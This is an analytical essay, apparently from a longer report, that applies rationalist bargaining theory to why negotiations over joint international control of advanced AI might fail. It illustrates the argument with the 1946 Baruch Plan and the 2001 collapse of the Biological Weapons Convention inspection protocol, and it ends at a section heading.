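# Why negotiations over joint control of advanced AI might fail despite mutual gains

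## The puzzle: refusing a deal from which everyone would gain

Under joint control of an AI system, two or more parties, usually states or companies, share decisions about building and using it. Most interest in joint control concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States and China lead AI development, and many American politicians and executives describe the two countries as racing to build the most advanced systems first. Such a race costs the participants money and exposes them to danger, so they have a reason to agree on an alternative. The bargaining theory most relevant to whether they will agree comes from the study of war.

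Joint control can take different forms. The most complete is a single system with several owners. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list proposals to concentrate advanced AI research in one international monopoly, modelled on the 1946 American plans for atomic energy. Alternatively, each country could keep its own systems under limits set by a common regulator, or the parties could hold vetoes over particular steps, such as starting a large training run or releasing a finished model. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines the regulator with the vetoes. A technical body maintains limits on AI research and deployment, and the United States and China sit on a council above it, where either can block decisions. In *The Artificial General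 Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a looser arrangement, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for telling military systems from civilian ones.

How much a party gives up depends on the form of joint control. A state that puts everything into a jointly owned project has no system of its own to fall back on if the deal collapses, while a state with a veto keeps its laboratories and can keep building.

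In return, the parties could develop AI with less haste, which is the benefit writers on the subject mention most. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition already makes AI companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences grow as the systems become more capable. Rendall and colleagues add that a race takes time and money away from alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and so raises the chance that people lose control of a system. A more obvious benefit is shared cost, since two rivals who build the same thing pay for it twice. A deal could also reduce the risk of war. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would let its owner overpower a nuclear-armed rival, the rival has grounds to attack the data centres before the system is ready. Nobody knows whether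 AI could confer that much power, but Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the fear of it might be enough to provoke an attack.

### The bargaining range

Both sides lose lives and money in wars, yet wars recur. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated this familiar fact as a puzzle. Suppose two states fight and end up with some division of territory. Had they agreed on the same division beforehand, each would hold the same land and both would have avoided the losses of war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this the inefficiency puzzle. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he likens it to an old paradox about strikes, in which a firm and its workers both lose income before signing a contract they could have signed at the start. Fearon argues that an explanation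 of war must show why the two governments could not find an alternative they both preferred, not just that fighting looked worthwhile to each.

The same argument applies to an AI race. Suppose the lead in advanced AI is worth 100. If A and B race, A wins with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The winner takes everything, and each side loses 10 by racing, win or lose. A therefore expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from racing, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. These are their outside options, or what each expects without an agreement.

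If A and B divide the prize instead of racing for it, A does better with any share above 50. B does better with any share above 30, which leaves A less than 70. Every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than the race, and these splits form the bargaining range.

The range is 20 wide because the race would cost the two sides 20 in total. Their outside options add up to 80 out of a prize of 100, which leaves 20 for a deal to distribute. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range moves up to 80–100 but stays 20 wide. A strong lead therefore gets A better terms but does not make a deal pointless, although front-runners sometimes suggest that it does.

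Racing may also destroy the prize. In Powell's version of the model, fighting destroys a fraction of whatever the states are fighting over. The same assumption suits AI, where the worry is that a hurried system escapes control. Suppose racing carries a 20% chance of destroying the prize for both. A's outside option falls to 0.8 × 60 − 10 = 38 and B's to 0.8 × 40 − 10 = 22, so the range now runs from 38 to 78. Its width of 40 consists of the 20 that the parties spend on racing and the 20 that racing destroys on average. For a prize worth V, a chance d of destruction, and costs c(A) and c(B), the width is dV + c(A) + c(B), which doesn't depend on the odds of winning.

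A more dangerous race therefore leaves more room for a deal. (This assumes that the joint project is itself safe. If it carried a 5% risk of its own, the parties would have 95 to divide and the range would shrink from 40 to 35.) Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival, in the spirit of the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". The range of 40 already allows for that attitude, because destruction and defeat are both valued at zero. If A and B count destruction as worse than defeat, say as −100, the range widens to 18–98. So although dread of losing explains why a state prefers racing to surrender, it does not explain why a state would choose racing over a split.

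Fearon's result needs three assumptions, none of which he thought strong. First, there must be some true probability that one side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side can be risk-seeking, so each must like half the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon compares a leader who fails this condition to a compulsive gambler, and offers only Hitler as a possible example. Third, the parties must be able to divide the prize finely enough for some split to fall within the range that both prefer to fighting.

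### Why the parties may miss it

Private information is something one party knows about its own strength, costs or intentions that the other cannot check. It hinders bargaining because each side has a motive to misrepresent what it knows, so the other discounts what it hears. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) extends this point from human buyers and sellers to AI agents that bargain with each other. According to Fearon, Japan knew before its 1904 war with Russia that its army was better than Russia supposed, but could hardly have proved it without revealing how it planned to fight.

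A commitment problem exists when a party would later gain by breaking a promise, so nobody believes the promise now. In 1939, Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them as leverage for further demands. The refusal led to a war that, according to Fearon, both sides wanted to avoid. Patell and Guest think this problem is especially severe for a state about to gain overwhelming power through AI, because a penalty that seems heavy today may seem trivial to the state once it has that power.

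An indivisible stake is a prize that the parties cannot split or share without losing most of its value. Fearon gives the throne of Spain as an example, but doubts that many stakes are indivisible by nature, because states can make side payments or take turns. Powell goes further and treats indivisibility as a kind of commitment problem.

Katzke and Futerman call the AI race a trust dilemma, which makes agreement look easier than the discussion so far suggests. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers restraint if the other also holds back, and races only if it expects the other to race. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state would rather race whatever the other does. Fearon was dismissive of trust dilemmas as an explanation of war, because two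 governments that both most want to cooperate can simply talk to each other. He seems right about a pure trust dilemma, but the problem of private information returns when each government suspects that the other would prefer to win alone.

The same paper gives an example of a state that takes the danger seriously and races anyway. The United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds one. It regards a Chinese victory as no better than a loss of control, so it builds. Katzke and Futerman present this as what a concern for national survival would predict, and on these numbers it is. But the example only compares racing with holding back unilaterally. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese system below 10% would reverse the choice. How far an agreement could reduce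 it depends largely on verification, the technical means and inspections by which each party checks that the other complies.

### Refusals without a mutual gain

Some refusals need none of these explanations. If no split leaves both parties better off than racing, a party that declines to share gives up nothing, and bargaining has not failed. Fearon argued against routinely assuming such deadlocks. His case is persuasive for war, which imposes losses on every side unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake. It is less clear-cut for racing to build AI, which can bring in revenue and produce useful things along the way, so a company may not see racing as a loss at all.

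If the race in the example had no costs or danger, A would expect 60 from it and B would expect 40. The range would shrink to a single point, where neither gains anything by agreeing. If only A thinks racing has no costs or danger, a range remains, because A wants at least 60 and B, who still fears the race, will concede up to 70. The range disappears entirely only if sharing itself is unwelcome. With the original numbers, suppose A counts any joint arrangement as a loss of 25, because it would have to open its laboratories to foreigners or live with a foreign veto. A then needs a share of 75 to match its outside option of 50, and B will not go above 70. A range exists only if the two parties' combined losses from racing are greater than their combined losses from sharing.

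The literature on war includes such cases. Slantchev shows that a state may borrow to arm itself even though the debt makes peace so expensive that no peaceful bargain remains, which leads to war without any hidden information or broken promises. A company that has borrowed heavily for data centres might similarly be unable to afford a slowdown. Powell describes states that attack because paying for deterrence year after year would cost more than one attempt to remove the threat. An AI agreement that required permanent inspection would also have running costs.

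Experts disagree about how large the danger is. Fearon himself, in an essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with a huge AI advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. A government that accepts this has less to fear from coming second, and less reason to make concessions for a deal. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in a long, murky period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might steady relations between states, and anyone who agrees with her will see a slowdown as a loss. Brundage, in the same volume, argues that the speed is the danger. Some leaders may not weigh these arguments at all. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, and they see little sign that the Trump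 administration cares whether such a system would be properly aligned.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Inspections and guarantees help parties that want a deal but cannot trust it, not a party that sees no gain in one. Side payments do not help such a party either, since they only change the split within a range of mutually acceptable deals that must already exist. It might change its mind if it saw better evidence of the danger, or if someone found a way to share control that required it to give up less. The two kinds of refusal are easy to confuse from outside, because a government that doubts its rival's word may find it more convenient to say it sees no danger, and one with no interest in sharing can object to the inspections instead.

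### States and companies are not single minds

The model treats each side as one rational actor with one set of preferences. Fearon acknowledged this, and he thought the domestic causes he left out were "very important empirically". One of them is that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. With AI, the gap between private benefit and public harm could be wide, because a company's owners would collect the profits of winning while everybody would suffer from a loss of control. In the example where racing has a 20% chance of destroying the prize, if the people who decide on each side feel only a tenth of the cost and a tenth of the danger, the range of deals they both prefer to racing runs from 57.8 to 61.8. That range is 4 wide, compared with 40 for their countries. Rules inside one country may not close the gap between private benefit and public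 harm. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) conclude in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that governance below the level of the state is insufficient when the private rewards of harmful conduct outweigh the disapproval it attracts.

Domestic politics can also block a deal that leaders want. Fearon observes that seventeenth-century rulers could trade territory in ways that nationalism later ruled out for their successors. In one of Powell's models, factions within a state cannot commit to a division of the gains among themselves, so the state fights a foreign war that it would have avoided if unified. Domestic politics may be a similar obstacle in AI policy. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, says the idea that China is racing for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United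 States. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, so an American president who wanted a deal would have to overcome that industry's opposition.

It is not even clear who should sign an agreement. Companies build the most advanced American systems, but a rival mostly fears what the American government would do with them. Patell and Guest mention that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. A promise from Washington that left out the companies would therefore reassure few people in Beijing. Governments also change, so even if a state makes large sacrifices to show that its intentions are peaceful, its next leaders may have different intentions.

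A bargain between A and B also loses value with every outsider who could take the prize while they hold back. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though most of these were presumably in no position to win.

Fearon defended treating states as rational and unified by arguing that nobody can tell how much domestic politics or irrationality contributes to a war without first working out what rational, unified states would have done. The same order suits the study of negotiations over joint control of AI. The first questions are what the parties could have gained over a race, and what each party, and the people who decided for it, expected to get without a deal. If there was a range of deals that all of them would have preferred to no deal, the next question is whether they failed to reach one because of hidden information, a promise nobody could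 believe, a stake they could not divide, or opposition at home. The last question is what change in the design of the arrangement would have persuaded the party that refused to agree.

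## The Baruch Plan, 1946: who gives up the advantage first

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority had taken control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union, which had none, answered that the Americans should destroy their bombs first. It tested a bomb of its own in August 1949, and within another decade the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them. Both governments said they wanted atomic weapons abolished, but they could not agree on the order of the steps. The order mattered because each step would have changed what each side could do if the other stopped cooperating.

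### An authority that would own the uranium

The first proposals came from people who had worked on the bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the plans that followed. In November 1945 Bush suggested proceeding in stages. Countries would share basic science, then admit inspectors, then exchange practical know-how, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. A month later the State Department relaxed the plan so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete.

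The most detailed plan appeared in March 1946. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, chaired the committee behind it, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the drafting. The committee thought inspection alone would fail, so it proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own every uranium and thorium mine and run every plant capable of making material for a bomb. Countries could still have power stations, using fuel and licences from the Authority. This would make inspection much easier, because any dangerous plant in other hands would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The Authority would also do its own weapons research. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the committee feared that an agency confined to policing would know too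 little to recognise a threat.

The committee also planned for the possibility that the arrangement would break down. The Authority would spread its plants over many countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would gain a decisive lead if each government seized the plants on its territory. In bargaining terms, the committee was trying to keep the parties' outside options roughly equal after they had signed.

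Other parts of the plan were weaker. It relied on "denaturing", adulterating reactor fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it, but other scientists soon pointed out that this would not reliably work. The plan gave no date for the United States to stop making bombs and did not settle what would happen to existing ones. It also avoided the subject of punishment, and *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, describes this omission as deliberate.

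President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and made several changes. The change that drew the most attention was about sanctions. In *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), the speech that opened the negotiation on 14 June, he demanded swift and certain punishment for violators and said that no country should be able to veto it. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five great powers could block action by the Security Council, so a great power that broke the agreement could have blocked its own punishment. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

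Two less prominent provisions had a greater effect on the balance between the two sides. Baruch wanted the Authority to survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its first tasks, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its deposits early. The United States would stop making bombs only after the parties had agreed on an adequate system of control and it was working effectively. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. The United States could learn what it wanted to know in the first stages while giving up little, then abandon the process if it disliked what it found.

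### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan five days later. It would have banned atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months after the treaty took effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. One committee would arrange the exchange of scientific information and another would monitor compliance. Both would be under the Security Council, where the veto would remain.

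The table shows what the two countries would have held at successive points under each plan. Baruch left the exact stages to be set in the Authority's charter, so the middle rows are approximate.

| Point in the sequence | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement, end of 1946 | About 7 bombs, plants to make more | No bomb, a crash programme, secrecy about its ore and progress |
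| Baruch: uranium survey | The same bombs and plants | Its programme, but with its ore deposits known |
| Baruch: Authority takes over dangerous plants | Its bombs, until control works fully | No bomb and no dangerous plants of its own |
| Baruch: control fully working | No bombs, but experience of building them | No bombs, and access to atomic energy through the Authority |
| Gromyko: three months after the treaty takes effect | No bombs, but plants and experience | No bombs, and most of its secrecy intact |
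| Gromyko: control bodies at work | Plants and experience, under inspection | Inspection, with a veto over any action against it |

Baruch's plan would have left the United States as the only country with bombs for a long period after the Soviet Union had exposed or surrendered the means of making them. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before it could tell whether the Soviet Union was building any.

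The Soviet position shifted during the autumn. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, complained that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose all verification. On 29 October Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the United Nations as a device for preserving the American monopoly. Nine days later he asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. The Soviet Union had now accepted inspection in principle, but it still wanted a ban on atomic weapons first, and it wanted to keep the veto.

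On 30 December the Commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The New York Herald Tribune, whose report appears in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, called the result a historic agreement but expected Gromyko to oppose it in the Security Council, where a Soviet veto could stop it. The talks continued after any hope of success was gone. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer was asking Baruch's successor to withdraw from them. In late 1948 Soviet diplomats still had instructions to treat a proposed system of production quotas as useless without a ban on the weapons. The Commission dissolved in 1949, the year of the first Soviet nuclear test.

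Baruch had spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which was probably the wrong issue. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, all thought the veto made little difference, and they seem to have been right. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, including with war, and no Security Council voting rule would restrain them or make the violator submit. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

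### Why a promise to pay later may not be enough

The greater difficulty was the commitment problem. Fearon described a version of it in 1995, and Powell generalised it in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Suppose A and B have to divide a prize worth 100 today and another worth 200 tomorrow. On either day, either side can force a showdown, in which the winner takes everything that remains and each side pays 10. B has a 50% chance of winning today, but A is getting stronger, and by tomorrow B's chance will be 10%. Both sides know all of this.

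A showdown today gives A and B 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140 each. Splitting the 300 evenly would give them 150 each, so both would be better off. To give B its 150, A could hand over all of today's 100 and promise another 50 tomorrow.

B should not believe the promise, because tomorrow A would get 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 from a showdown but only 150 after paying B the 50. A will therefore let B have at most 200 − 170 = 30 tomorrow. With today's 100, B can count on at most 130, which is 10 less than it would get from a showdown today. So B forces the showdown today, and both end up worse off than under the even split.

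Everyone in the example has accurate information, and today A sincerely wants to hand over the prize. But A can't do so until later, and it has no way to bind itself now.

Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down, even when both sides have complete information, if waiting will improve the rising side's outside option by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what the parties would save by avoiding a showdown now. In the example, A's outside option improves by 30, from 140 to 170, while the surplus is only 20.

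A slower shift makes a deal possible again. If B's chance falls to 15% instead of 10%, the most A can credibly offer rises to 140, and B is indifferent. At 20%, A can offer up to 150, which leaves room for agreement. These figures assume that A will offer B as much tomorrow as its own interest allows. If A instead gives B only what B could get from a showdown tomorrow, B's chance must stay at 25% or above to make waiting worthwhile.

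Spreading the same fall in B's chance of winning over smaller steps also helps. Suppose the 300 arrives in three instalments of 100, with B's chance at 50%, then 30%, then 10%. A can offer B the whole first instalment, and B enters the second round with a showdown worth 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50. B's total is then 150, compared with 140 from an immediate showdown, even if A later offers B no more than a showdown would give it.

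A more damaging showdown has a similar effect. If each side loses 15 instead of 10, B expects 135 from fighting and can count on up to 135 from waiting. Powell adds that a loan or foreign aid could make an agreement possible by letting A pay more today.

The same mechanism appears in models of very different conflicts. In Acemoglu and Robinson's work on political transitions, which Powell discusses, a rich elite stages a coup during an economic crisis. The government would promise low taxes to prevent the coup, but the elite knows that once the economy recovers, it will no longer be able to threaten one and the promise will lapse.

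It is less certain how often power shifts fast enough in practice. Powell admits that the condition requires a very large shift, and that a side which sees itself weakening can usually spend more on arms. He also calls it a research bet to explain long conflicts by commitment problems rather than private information. His evidence for the bet is that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, by which time both sides should have a good idea of each other's strength.

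Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) tested the two explanations in the laboratory. Conflict was much more common when subjects faced a commitment problem. Private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. This supports Powell's conjecture, at least among people bargaining over laboratory stakes, without armies or legislatures.

### Whose position was about to fall

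In 1946 either country could have been B, depending on whether they reached an agreement.

Without an agreement, the United States was the declining side, because its nuclear monopoly would end when the Soviet Union built a bomb. A showdown would have meant preventive war, which prominent people advocated. Zaidi and Dafoe name the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a scheme for world peace.

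Under the model, the United States had little reason to force a showdown, which may be why it did not. A showdown would have been extremely damaging, and the American advantage seemed likely to decline slowly. The Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe, and the American arsenal was tiny, with 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later. The American public was also tired of war. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb.

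An agreement would itself have caused a faster shift in power. In the summer of 1946, the Soviet Union could still refuse a deal and carry on building a bomb. The first survey under Baruch's plan would have weakened that option. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would find the mines and plants that an American attack would need to destroy. The United States would have disarmed in return, but only at the end, when the Soviet Union would have had the least power to insist on it. Wallace made the same criticism to Truman in July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding "whether we want to continue to play the game".

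Each government had proposed a sequence in which the other became weaker first. Gromyko's sequence would have put the United States in B's place. After three months, the United States would have had no bombs and would have depended on the word of the Soviet Union, a closed country, that it had none either.

Smaller, matched steps are the natural remedy, as in the version with three instalments. For example, the United States could have stopped making bombs on the day the uranium survey began, then surrendered part of its stock as each group of Soviet plants came under the Authority. The State Department's overlapping stages of December 1945 left room for such steps, and scattering the plants to maintain a strategic balance would have limited the damage if either side walked out. Baruch's speech retained the plan to scatter the plants but left American disarmament until last.

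Even if both sides had moved in matched steps, information would have been a problem, because it is hard to hand over gradually and impossible to take back. A country that revealed the locations of its mines and reactors would also have shown foreigners what to bomb. American disarmament, by contrast, could have been undone. Destroying the bombs would not have destroyed their builders' skill, and the Soviet Union could reasonably expect the Americans to be quicker at rebuilding. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the United States enough information without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union.

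### Whether a better order would have been enough

Some historians think the design of the plan made no difference, because Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, he was hostile to foreign missions on Soviet soil, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race much. The autumn cables do not refute this. Holloway warns that Stalin's close attention to the negotiations does not mean he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. A reasonable-sounding counter-proposal was useful to him either way, because it denied the United States the political benefits of its monopoly.

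The best-known testimony for this view comes from Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb. But he added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This suggests that Stalin refused to disarm because he did not believe Truman would, which is a commitment problem. If Stalin had wanted the bomb for its own sake, he would have had no need to consider what Truman would do. He may have had both motives, and a recollection from so long afterwards cannot separate them.

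The American offer was not entirely sincere either. In Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the administration had lost what hope it had in international control by mid-1946, and both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda. Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Baruch and his advisers thought it was the most the United States could safely offer. They were content with no deal because they expected the United States would then keep its superiority for decades.

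That expectation was wrong, and it made the United States less willing to compromise. If Groves's estimate of twenty years had been right, the United States could have refused to compromise for a long time and lost very little. If the monopoly would last only four years, as Bush and Conant estimated, there was a case for trading it away early, while it was still worth something. Bush and Conant were right, as the first Soviet test came just over four years after the first American one.

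Secrecy helps to explain why the worse estimate prevailed. Groves based his confidence partly on a secret American effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. By December 1945 he claimed it was almost complete, but he did not tell the people he was arguing with about it. Security rules kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from making the opposite case effectively, and Truman took Groves's view. Secrecy also hid the weakness of the American arsenal from the American government itself. In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 bombs, many times more than existed, and Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the real number in 1947.

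This private information was unusual because the American negotiators did not have it either. It is hard to say whether disclosing it would have helped. If Stalin had known that the United States had only a handful of bombs, he might have feared the early stages of Baruch's plan less, because the Americans would have had less to threaten him with during those stages. But he might equally have concluded that he could catch up soon and needed no agreement, a possibility that worried American officials.

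Soviet espionage affected both sides of the bargain. Spies at Los Alamos passed on information that made a bomb quicker for the Soviet Union to build, which improved its outside option. In February 1946, a month before the Acheson–Lilienthal report came out, news of a spy ring turned the American public against sharing anything. Historians disagree about how much the news changed official policy. The American government also published its own account of the bomb project in August 1945. Groves approved the publication and thought it would be of little use to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

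Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each sufficient to make the plan fail. They doubt that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have changed the result. To find a world in which international control succeeds, they have to imagine much larger differences, such as Stalin dying in 1945, two powers of roughly equal strength, or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status. Equal strength is the most interesting of these for the theory because it would have removed the question of who disarms first. Two countries with similar arsenals could have given up similar things on the same day, but the United States had bombs and the Soviet Union had only a half-finished programme, so they had nothing equivalent to exchange.

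The plan's failure had more than one sufficient cause, which also limits how much the case can prove about sequencing. Baruch's order of steps gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse, and even a Soviet government that sincerely wanted international control would probably have refused it. Nobody had the chance to find out whether Stalin's government would have accepted a fairer order.

### What Zaidi and Dafoe draw from the case

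The study examines the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about powerful technologies, AI in particular. It acknowledges the limits of a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so it focuses more on how officials formed their views than on the final outcome.

Zaidi and Dafoe's most hopeful finding is that the idea of international control got so far. Within a year of first using the atomic bomb, the United States, the only country that had it, adopted an official policy of giving the weapon up on certain conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to how spectacular the bomb was and to a recent war that had discredited ordinary diplomacy. Scientists gave the idea much of its content and public standing, although diplomats often thought them naive and security officials thought them dangerous.

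Support for international control was broad but shallow. Some supporters saw the world in terms of national power and backed the idea because it was popular, would embarrass the Soviet Union if it failed, or kept the subject inside their own department. They were often the most influential supporters, and they were quick to withdraw their support. Zaidi and Dafoe also noticed that two senior officials, Byrnes and the war secretary Henry Stimson, were most active in promoting international control when their careers were ending and they had little to lose. They suggest that advocates look for allies among officials about to leave office.

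Domestic politics did harm that had little to do with the Soviet Union. Congress was also deciding whether soldiers or civilians should run the American atomic programme, and that dispute divided the parties over international control as well and took up the scientists' time. Truman chose Baruch as a concession to Congress and soon regretted it.

Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between the bomb and AI, some of which favour agreement today. The great powers know more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and their interests conflict less completely. Other differences make agreement harder. Private companies build AI, it already has wide economic uses, and a dangerous AI system is far harder for outsiders to detect than a nuclear test.

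Nuclear weapons stop adding much to a country's security once it has enough to retaliate after any attack, so a country that falls somewhat behind can still be safe. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which AI would level off in the same way. If it does not, a leader who shares an advantage or a follower who agrees to stop catching up may be risking more than either side was asked to risk in 1946.

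## The failed inspection protocol for biological weapons, 2001: checking without exposing secrets

In July 2001 the United States rejected a plan to inspect laboratories and factories under the treaty that bans biological weapons. It raised a fear similar to the Soviet Union's in 1946 about what foreign inspectors would learn. About 55 countries had been negotiating the plan, and more than 50 of them had just endorsed its latest text as the basis for an agreement.

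### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes. It permits peaceful work on the same germs, and it did not set up an inspection body. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can raise the matter with it directly or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

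The Soviet Union joined the convention and violated it on a large scale. The United States had announced during the treaty negotiations the destruction of its stockpile, so the Soviet Union kept a weapon that its rival had given up. American intelligence took years to establish the violation, according to State Department testimony from a July 2001 hearing, published in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002).

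Members began negotiating a remedy in 1995, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. It was to be a protocol, a legally binding addition to the convention. By 2001 the draft was 343 pages long, with many disputed passages in brackets. The chairman, Tibor Toth, replaced it with a 218-page compromise. Each country would make annual declarations about its biodefence work, its high-security laboratories, its research on listed germs and some of its production plants. Small teams would visit a random selection of the declared sites, with at most seven visits a year to any one country, and the host would decide what they could see. A country could also demand an investigation of a particular site or a suspicious outbreak of disease.

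On 25 July Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, announced that the United States would not support the text even with changes, and the talks collapsed. Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, called the announcement a double rejection because it ruled out both the draft and further negotiation of such an agreement.

### The American case and the replies

Mahley argued that the inspections would not catch cheats. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said that thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites could do work relevant to the ban, and that the list kept changing. Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, had given Congress the technical reasons two weeks earlier. A useful stock of chemical weapons requires many tons of agent, but a comparable biological stock weighs pounds, and the equipment fits inside an ordinary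 building. Even breweries and yogurt makers have suitable equipment. A cheat could work at an undeclared site, or clean up a declared one before inspectors arrived. Inspectors who did find something would still have to work out what it was for, because the convention bans germs only for certain purposes.

Mahley also thought that fully declaring the American biodefence programme, the largest that any participant had described, would put sensitive information at unacceptable risk. Inspections could expose drug companies' secrets too, since a plant's capacity hints at the sales its owner expects, and the layout of a production line may show why it is efficient. A company could refuse to show inspectors such things, but refusing might arouse suspicion.

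Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, answered Mahley's speech almost line by line. They thought he should have compared the protocol with the existing convention, which provided for no visits. The negotiators had meant to list only the most relevant sites, which numbered 30 to 50 in Canada and about 40 in Italy, according to surveys. The United States complained that the declarations would be incomplete, but it had itself bargained down the number of biodefence and production sites that countries would declare.

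Pearson and colleagues said that eleven practice visits, mostly to vaccine plants and other industrial sites, had put little confidential information at risk. They argued that seven visits a year would hardly burden American industry, when the Food and Drug Administration alone made some 22,000 inspections. They also quoted Mahley's own testimony to Congress from September 2000, in which he said that the United States had lost no secrets through chemical weapons inspections and that he was confident biological secrets would be equally well protected by the time a protocol was in place.

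The supporters had the stronger argument about secrets, but their evidence was incomplete. The American government had held no official trial visits at American drug companies, which did not want competitors to see the results. Countries that favoured inspection had also arranged many of the trial visits that did take place, so these could not show what a hostile visitor might learn.

The supporters conceded much more about catching cheats. James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador who favoured the protocol, told the hearing that it would neither reliably detect a secret programme nor deter every government from starting one. He claimed only that a cheat could never be sure a visit or a defector would not expose it, and that foreign governments tend to overrate American intelligence. He expected a government with a secret programme to stay out of the protocol altogether. Staying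 out would have identified a cheat only if every honest government joined, and the United States was about to stay out for reasons of its own.

The talks might have failed anyway. Some delegations wanted to end export controls on biological technology, which the United States would not consider. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks, also reported that some diplomats suspected certain countries of endorsing the text to score "cheap points" before the United States rejected it, as everyone expected.

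Without a deal, the United States could rely on its own intelligence services and biodefence. By Mahley's account, the protocol offered nothing better, so there was no deal that both sides would have preferred to having none. If the supporters were right about the risks, he had underestimated what a deal was worth.

### Hidden strength and the temptation to bluff

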